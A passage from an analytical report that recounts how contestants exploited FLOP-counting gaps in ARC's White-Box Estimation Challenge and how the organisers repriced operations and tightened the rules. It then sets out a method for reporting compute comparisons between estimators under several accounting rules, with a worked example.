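The number of points $N$ affects the score when a method's error does not fall exactly in proportion to $1/N$. If the error falls like $N^{-\alpha}$, the score above the floor is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so it is best to use the whole budget if $\alpha$ is above 1 and to stop at the floor if it is below. Both cases occurred. skye_nygaard replaced random inputs with a fixed set of very evenly spread points and measured an $\alpha$ of about 1.2, so the full set scored best. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes another entry based on evenly spread points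 that scored best with about 20,000 of them. Using 40,000 lowered its error by 42% but made its score 15% worse.

The size of the floor can decide whether sampling beats a deterministic method that uses few FLOPs. WhestBench's documentation, written for the warm-up budget of $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs, lowers the floor to 0.1, and Phase 1 kept that value. The documentation reports that covariance propagation, the $K = 2$ version of the cumulant method, has an error of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ and uses 404 million FLOPs, about 0.6% of the budget.

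The documentation gives no matching score for plain sampling, but we can estimate one. With these random weights, the average squared activation is 1. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of about 0.83, which is the average squared mean, so a single sampled pass has a variance of about 0.17. Averaging 65,000 passes gives an error of $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

| Floor on the multiplier | Score of covariance propagation | Score of sampling |
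|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.1 | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.5 | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Without a floor, covariance propagation would be 12 times better than sampling. With a floor of 0.1 it is slightly worse, and with 0.5 it is seven times worse. AIcrowd has a floor to prevent inaccurate estimators from winning because they use very little compute. This is sound because repeating a deterministic calculation doesn't make it more accurate, so the compute it saves doesn't help someone who needs a smaller error.

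### Undercharged operations

Entrants soon found operations for which flopscope counted too few FLOPs. In the discussion under AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, the participant jamespayor pointed out that it counted the same number of FLOPs for multiplying complex numbers as for multiplying real ones. A sampler could therefore store two inputs as the real and imaginary parts of one complex array, multiply it by the real weights, and get both results for the FLOP count of one. Another participant admitted that their two latest entries used accounting tricks and that their true score should be about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Others complained that they could no longer tell which leaderboard scores were real.

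Other gaps in the FLOP count came from different ways of writing the same calculation. AIcrowd found that flopscope could undercount tensordot, a general form of matrix multiplication, and moved all such operations to one counting routine. A narrower tensordot bug remained for arrays with very many dimensions, where flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions. This roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could use within the budget. According to jamesrahenry, the participant who disclosed this bug had used it to score $8.62 \times 10^{-8}$ but did not select that entry for the final evaluation.

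williawa, in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides*, reported a more roundabout method. The product $AW$ is also the solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the inverse of $W$. Flopscope undercharged for solving many such systems at once, so an entrant could run a large sampler by rewriting each layer as a set of equations. The top entry at the time did this. Even the random number generators had a gap at first. AIcrowd's *Changelog* records that some of them bypassed the count completely until AIcrowd corrected them.

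Some savings were harder to classify. A ReLU turns about half of a layer's values into zeros, and multiplying by them is wasted work. Flopscope counts compute by the size of an array, whatever values it contains, so these multiplications count against an entrant's budget unless the program removes the zeros and uses smaller arrays. jamespayor estimated that removing them by hand could halve the compute counted for sampling, and suggested that flopscope exclude them automatically. AIcrowd postponed the decision. By the end of Phase 1, many published entries were running a small pilot sample to find neurons that never or rarely fire, then leaving those neurons out. In one entry, this reduced the counted compute by about 8% and changed the error by only 0.07%.

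Fast matrix multiplication saved more. Strassen's method divides each matrix into four blocks and finds the product with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it needs more additions. skye_nygaard applied a variant recursively to five levels, which leaves $7^5 = 16{,}807$ small products instead of $8^5 = 32{,}768$. The points and weights did not change, so the estimates differed only by rounding.

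| Matrix multiplication | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $2.283 \times 10^{-7}$ | 98.86% | $2.257 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Strassen–Winograd | $2.282 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64.27% | $1.464 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The score improved by a factor of 1.54, and the error barely changed. Wu and colleagues had excluded this kind of saving by assuming ordinary matrix multiplication for every method. In the contest, the saving mainly helps entries that spend most of their budget on large matrix products, as samplers do.

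AIcrowd allowed Strassen's method, which reduces the number of operations, but closed the loophole of packing two numbers into one complex number, which only hides half the operations from the counter. This distinction is reasonable if the FLOP count should reflect the actual amount of computation.

Bit-packing is a borderline case. A program can store 32 yes-or-no values in one 32-bit integer and process them all with a single operation. AIcrowd permitted this because flopscope can't distinguish a packed integer from an ordinary one. But AIcrowd warned that the Alignment Research Center might still disqualify an entry that used the technique mainly to fit more samples into the budget.

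### New prices in July

On 24 July, AIcrowd switched the graders to a new list of FLOP counts per operation and began regrading the affected entries (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 update*, 2026).

| Operation | Old charge | New charge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 32-bit numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplying 64-bit numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplying complex numbers | 1 | 6 or more |
| Copying or joining arrays, per element written | 0 | 1 |
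| Looking up or sorting elements, per element written | 0 | 4 |

The charge for 64-bit numbers stops entrants from packing two 32-bit values into one 64-bit value. The charges for moving data stop them from precomputing a large table and looking up answers without using any of the FLOP budget.

The new counting rules also roughly doubled the FLOP count of programs that kept NumPy's default of 64-bit numbers. *Phase 1 write-up* reports that one team's cumulant-propagation entry went from 16.9% of the budget to 30.0%, and its score worsened from $9.97 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.77 \times 10^{-6}$. The team converted its other entry, which used sampling, to 32-bit numbers and resubmitted it. The error stayed the same, and the score went from $3.17 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3.07 \times 10^{-7}$. The sampling entry's score had been about three times better than the cumulant entry's and was now almost six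 times better, although the accuracy of both entries was unchanged.

Participants disagreed about whether an operation's FLOP count should depend on numerical precision. jamespayor, who had reported the problem with complex numbers, liked counting 32-bit and 64-bit operations the same because it was simpler. Another participant argued that 16-bit operations should count for half as many FLOPs as 32-bit ones, since some hardware runs them about twice as fast. AIcrowd kept the two counts equal for the time being.

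### The price of uncounted time

The most serious dispute was about how to count time spent outside flopscope. AIcrowd counted each second as $10^{11}$ FLOPs, roughly the speed of one processor core, but each program had 16 virtual processors during grading. Some entrants ran their own compiled code on several cores at once, while only one core's work counted against their budget. In effect, they were running large samplers that flopscope could not measure.

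AIcrowd then restricted entrants' code to a single core. One participant replied that the rate charged was still too low, because a modern core can multiply matrices at $1.5$ to $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs per second. After the change, some entries still did only about 1/100,000 of their charged work through flopscope.

Yet the same rate for converting uncounted seconds to FLOPs was very high for ordinary code, so no single rate could suit both slow bookkeeping and optimised matrix code. jamesrahenry gives timings for one entry that spent 40.8 seconds on counted operations and 0.17 seconds on uncounted ones. The uncounted work took 0.4% of the elapsed time but made up 12% of the entry's FLOP total. The counted operations ran at about $3 \times 10^9$ FLOPs per second, so a second of uncounted time added roughly 33 times as many FLOPs to the total as a second of counted time.

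The charge also made the FLOP count a poor guide to the final score. skye_nygaard tested a version that saved 524 million counted operations but added about 2.2 seconds of uncounted time. The saving was enough to offset only 5.2 milliseconds, while the added time was equivalent to $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, or most of the Phase 1 budget.

Scores also depend on how the grader separates an entrant's own time from flopscope's overhead. AIcrowd changed this method during the warm-up. According to its *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, the change affected every score, so it regraded all the entries.

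### The organisers' case and the objections

AIcrowd gives four reasons for calculating FLOPs from array sizes instead of measuring time. The same code always gets the same count, the count doesn't depend on the hardware, other programs running on the machine don't affect it, and one can predict the total by adding up the individual operations. The Alignment Research Center also chose this approach because it wanted entrants to concentrate on designing algorithms instead of writing highly optimised code, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It warned from the start that the counter was "definitely hackable".

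Deducting uncounted time from the FLOP budget undermined the first three of those advantages. A participant reported in the post *Recommendation* that identical files received noticeably different scores at different times, because the elapsed time depended on how busy the graders were. The participant suggested that AIcrowd could limit how much uncounted time an entry may use, make each second of it count for more FLOPs to match fast hardware, or forbid uncounted computation and score only the counted FLOPs. The participant preferred the last option but acknowledged that it would restrict the libraries and compiled code that the rules then allowed.

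Counting FLOPs also did not stop entrants from putting much of their effort into optimisation. They rearranged exact calculations so that flopscope would count fewer FLOPs. One entrant cut the count by 6.7% this way and left the error almost unchanged. The contest therefore rewarded a different optimisation skill from writing fast code for a particular chip. The Alignment Research Center dealt with this partly through a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. It states in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and careful performance work.

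### Phase 1 standings and the Phase 2 rules

The Alignment Research Center expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. In Phase 1 they mostly did not. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) had increased the depth from 8 layers to 32, which is hard on cumulant propagation because its errors build up from layer to layer. These are some of the scores that jamesrahenry lists after the last public regrading in August:

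| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best public entry, method unpublished | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Evenly spread points with a cumulant-based correction | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Plain sampling | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Improved cumulant propagation without sampling | $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The regrading also removed two entries from the top of the leaderboard, with scores of $9.5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Their errors were lower than any published technique could explain. Nearly all other scores stayed the same. However, the published methods may not be typical of the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one participant who found 864 entries that scored better than their own, almost none of them documented.

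The budget also excluded some cumulant methods. According to Wu and colleagues' published formulas, the third-order version that needs the least compute uses about 55% of the warm-up budget. For the Phase 1 network, even the less compute-intensive of their two main third-order versions uses about 1.7 times the budget. Sampling can always fit the budget because it can use any number of passes.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets stricter rules, which require all computation to go through flopscope and ban compiled code, other numerical libraries and parallel threads. Uncounted time is no longer penalised unless an entry uses more than 0.4 seconds of it per network, in which case the entry gets zeros for its estimates. Within that time, Python may only organise the work and choose the next operation. These rules are close to the remedy favoured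 in *Recommendation*.

AIcrowd also made the network four times wider and half as deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. jamesrahenry's measurements support that choice. At width 256 and 32 layers, a simple analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate for the same FLOPs. At width 1,024, the analytic method was more accurate up to a depth of at least about 48 layers, so it should be clearly more accurate at 16. But the third-order method that Wu and colleagues published would take about four times the Phase 2 budget, so entrants would have to find a version that needs fewer FLOPs or use only covariances.

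AIcrowd planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026 but later extended the entry deadline to 17 October. A participant's post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The Phase 1 scores above come from the public leaderboard. AIcrowd instead decides the prizes by rerunning selected entries on new, unseen networks, and it reserved the right to correct how it counts FLOPs again if it found another exploit.

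## Testing and reporting whether a ranking survives

AIcrowd had to choose one accounting rule because it was awarding prizes. Researchers who compare estimators can instead publish each method's operation counts, total them under several rules, and report which rankings hold under all of them. They need to decide which counts to log before running the program, because they can't recover the others afterward.

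### Start with the decision

The purpose of a comparison determines how many targets it should cover, how accurate the estimates must be, and which resource is scarce. For example, setup matters far more to an auditor checking one harmful output than to a team screening hundreds. A claim that one algorithm is better in general needs evidence from a range of budgets, model sizes and numbers of targets.

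*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. With equal training data, Muon had a lower average loss than AdamW on all four tasks, but it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. With equal time on one chip, Muon still won by about 20% on two image tasks, while AdamW won by 3% to 7% on two language tasks. For these small language models, Muon is therefore the better choice when text is scarce, and AdamW is better when chip time is scarce. Both comparisons used settings chosen for equal data, so tuning for equal time might change the equal-time result.

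### Log raw counts

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of methods that search through possible lines of reasoning, could not compare published results at equal compute. Many papers had left out the tokens used by the models that score partial answers, and only the original logs could supply them. The survey proposes that future papers report generation, scoring, external checking and elapsed time separately. A rare-event comparison needs a longer list, which can also serve as a reporting template:

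| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, number of targets and required accuracy |
| Forward passes | Number, prompt length, and positions where the program computes logits |
| Backward passes | Number, and whether they include weight gradients |
| Tokens | Tokens generated and scored, separately for each model, including judges |
| Partial passes | Number, and which part of the model runs |
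| Other arithmetic | FLOPs for fitting, sorting and similar work, and the multiply-add convention |
| Sequential rounds | Steps that must wait for an earlier one, and the batch size |
| Setup | The same counts for work shared between targets |
| Tuning | The same counts, and the number of settings tried |
| Elapsed time | Seconds, type and number of chips, and software |
| Results | Error at each budget, number of repeats, and totals under each rule |

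The counts should include discarded and cancelled work. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a system that cancels some replies early, and notes that its log can miss computation done before the cancellation, so its figures for wasted compute are lower bounds. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state what their cost figures exclude and to explain any difference between planned and actual use.

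Separate counts let readers replace a FLOP estimate they disagree with. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) gives every training run $10^{20}$ FLOPs and keeps a separate counter for each kind of work. For likelihood calculations with backpropagation, it counts 4 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the usual 6. A reader who thinks 6 is right can recalculate the total from the counters without repeating the experiment.

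### Apply at least two rules

Reporting both FLOPs and chip time (seconds summed over all chips) works well for most comparisons, because each covers what the other misses. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that such measures can rank image classifiers differently. EfficientNets were among the most accurate for a given number of FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed. The paper recommended plotting results against every available measure and limiting claims to the setup tested.

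Call counts can be an even worse guide to FLOPs. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) studies language models that sort search results. Some sorting algorithms cut the number of model calls by about 90% but remained far less efficient in FLOPs than scoring each document once.

A ranking sometimes holds under both ways of counting compute. *Later Is Better* (2026) compares two schedules for removing tokens from image models at nearly equal FLOPs. The schedules' measured speeds differed by less than 0.5%, so the comparisons also hold at nearly equal running time.

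Timings need a baseline from the same machine. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), one configuration made a program 17% faster on one machine but only 0.5% faster on another of the same hardware model. *COCO* (Hansen, Tušar and colleagues, 2016), a platform for testing optimisation algorithms, recommends a separate timing experiment that reports seconds per function evaluation. Readers can then convert COCO's main results from function evaluations into time.

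A single score can also combine two measures. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives FLOPs a weight of 0.1 and the longest sequence of forward passes a weight of 0.9. Such a score is useful only if both parts are available separately, since another user may need different weights.

### Plot error against compute

For each rule, the main result should be a plot of error against total compute, with one curve per method. In a companion paper, *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe two ways to read such a plot. One can fix the budget and compare errors, or fix the error and compare budgets. They prefer the second because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, whereas halving an error may be easy or hard. For an unbiased estimator, halving the error always takes four times the compute, so both readings give the same information. But if a method's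 accuracy levels off, fixing the error also shows which accuracies it cannot reach.

The ranking of two methods can change with the budget, and a comparison at a single budget won't show this. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the ten attempts did better only once the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, they did better from about 23,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets. Hansen, Tušar and colleagues suggest steps such as 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 times the number of variables, and note that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them.

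Average errors can also hide differences between targets. In *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, Moré and Wild (2008) proposed the data profile, which plots the share of problems solved against the budget. They measure the budget in units of $n + 1$ function evaluations for a problem with $n$ variables, enough for a finite-difference gradient. Three optimisers needed about 20, 35 and 55 units to solve half of one set of smooth problems. The OptiProfiler software by Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026) produces these plots automatically.

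A rare-event version could plot the share of targets whose estimates fall within a factor of two of the reference. Suppose method A gets 40% of targets right with 10,000 forward passes and never improves, while method B gets none right before 50,000 passes and 60% from then on. Method A is better for budgets between 10,000 and 50,000 passes, and B is better above that. Moré and Wild use a similar example to show why the budget matters.

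One COCO measure does not work for rare-event estimators. When some runs fail, COCO divides the evaluations used in all runs by the number of successful runs, which estimates the compute needed if the user restarts until a run succeeds. Users can check whether an optimiser has found a good enough value, but they usually can't check whether a rare-event estimate is accurate, so they wouldn't know when to stop restarting.

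A comparison can also plot performance against the number of tuning settings tried. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings per optimizer and task, then shuffled the results 10,000 times to estimate how good the best of the first few would be. With one random setting, Muon's average loss was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of ten settings, the gaps were 0.7% and 0.1%. The same calculation would work for an importance sampler's temperature and needs no new runs.

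### A worked example

Suppose two invented estimators measure the probability of rare outputs from the same language model. The gradient sampler draws new prompts for each target and computes an input gradient for each prompt. The splitter stores activations once, then repeatedly changes them and runs only the last part of the model. The table shows the compute each needs for a 10% relative error.

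| Raw counts | Gradient sampler | Splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared setup | None | 60,000 forward passes |
| Work per target | 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes | 1,000,000 partial passes |
| Sequential rounds per target | 80 | 500 |
| Tuning | 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes | 30,000,000 partial passes |

A forward pass counts as 1 under both rules. In FLOPs, a backward pass counts as 1 and a partial pass as 0.01. In chip time, they count as 1.2 and 0.03, because the small partial passes use the chip less efficiently. Without tuning, the totals are:

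| Targets | Sampler, FLOPs | Splitter, FLOPs | Sampler, time | Splitter, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 44,000 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 90,000 | 132,000 | 150,000 |
| 100 | 4,000,000 | 1,060,000 | 4,400,000 | 3,060,000 |

The sampler ranks first for one target and the splitter ranks first for a hundred under every counting rule. For three targets, the ranking depends on the rule, because the splitter uses fewer FLOPs but the sampler uses less chip time.

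To find how far the prices could change before the winner does, let $b$ be the price of a backward pass, $p$ the price of a partial pass, and $T$ the number of targets. The splitter wins if

$$60{,}000 + 10^6\,T p < 20{,}000\,T(1 + b), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 0.02(1 + b) - \frac{0.06}{T}.$$

With one target, the right-hand side is negative unless $b$ is above 2, so the sampler would win even if partial passes counted as zero. With a hundred targets and $b = 1$, the splitter wins as long as a partial pass counts as less than about 0.039. With three targets, the break-even value is 0.020 if $b = 1$ and 0.024 if $b = 1.2$. Both lie between the two values used for a partial pass, 0.01 and 0.03, so the rules give different rankings.

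When the compute per operation is uncertain for many types of operation, two calculations are enough to test whether a ranking holds. One uses the value in each range that most favours the first method, and the other uses the value that most favours the second. The difference between the methods' total compute is linear in these values, so if the same method has the lower total in both calculations, it has the lower total for every combination of values within the ranges.

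The measured errors are uncertain too. If the sampler really needed 24,000 prompts per target instead of 20,000, its time for three targets would be 158,400, and the splitter would rank ahead of it under both rules. The report should therefore give the break-even value with an interval based on repeated runs.

Tuning also changes the result for three targets. It adds 200,000 to the sampler's FLOP total and 300,000 to the splitter's, so the sampler now has the lower total, at 320,000 against 390,000. The sampler also takes less time, at 352,000 against 1,050,000. The winners for one and a hundred targets stay the same. For three targets, a team that can reuse published settings has no single best method, but the sampler is the better choice for a team that has to tune.

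All of these totals are for a 10% error. Suppose that the splitter needs 180,000 partial passes per target for a 20% error, and that bias prevents it from getting below 6%. For three targets, without tuning, the totals would be:

| Relative error | Sampler, FLOPs | Splitter, FLOPs | Sampler, time | Splitter, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30,000 | 65,400 | 33,000 | 76,200 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 90,000 | 132,000 | 150,000 |
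| 5% | 480,000 | Not reached | 528,000 | Not reached |

The FLOP curves cross twice. The splitter wins only at intermediate accuracy, where its setup has paid off and its bias is still tolerable.

### Signs of a faulty comparison

Several of these faults appear in the comparisons already described:

- The baseline gets new samples for each target when one set could serve them all, as happened to naive sampling in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.
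- The total includes gradients for one method but not for another, as in Parulekar and Liu's FLOP counts.
- The total leaves out tuning, or one method had many more settings to choose from.
- The paper reports only one budget, or only a combined score without the counts behind it.
- The baseline is unreasonably weak. In *AutoTuneBench*, one optimised program was 10.6 times faster than a naive version but only 2.03 times faster than a reasonable one.
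- The authors shrank the baseline to match compute. Dehghani and colleagues cite a comparison in which the baseline had 20 million parameters and the proposed model had 425 million.
- One method reports its best result from many tries and the other its result from a single try. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that a mismatch of this kind accounted for 46% of a measured margin.

### Choosing a favourable rule

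One objection to using several rules is that authors can emphasise whichever one favours their method. In the worked example, supporters of either estimator could publish a true headline about three targets. Requiring everyone to use one rule wouldn't solve this, because people would design methods to suit it, as entrants did in AIcrowd's contest.

A better remedy is to choose the main rule before running the experiment and publish the raw counts afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues fixed their settings and analysis before they opened the test data. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* lists the earliest dated record of each prediction and discloses that two of the predictions were in a plan without version history.

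Fixing the rule in advance protects compute comparisons less than accuracy comparisons. Authors usually know roughly how many passes and gradients their method needs before they run anything, so they can still choose a rule that favours it. Reporting raw counts protects readers better, because they can then apply a different rule.
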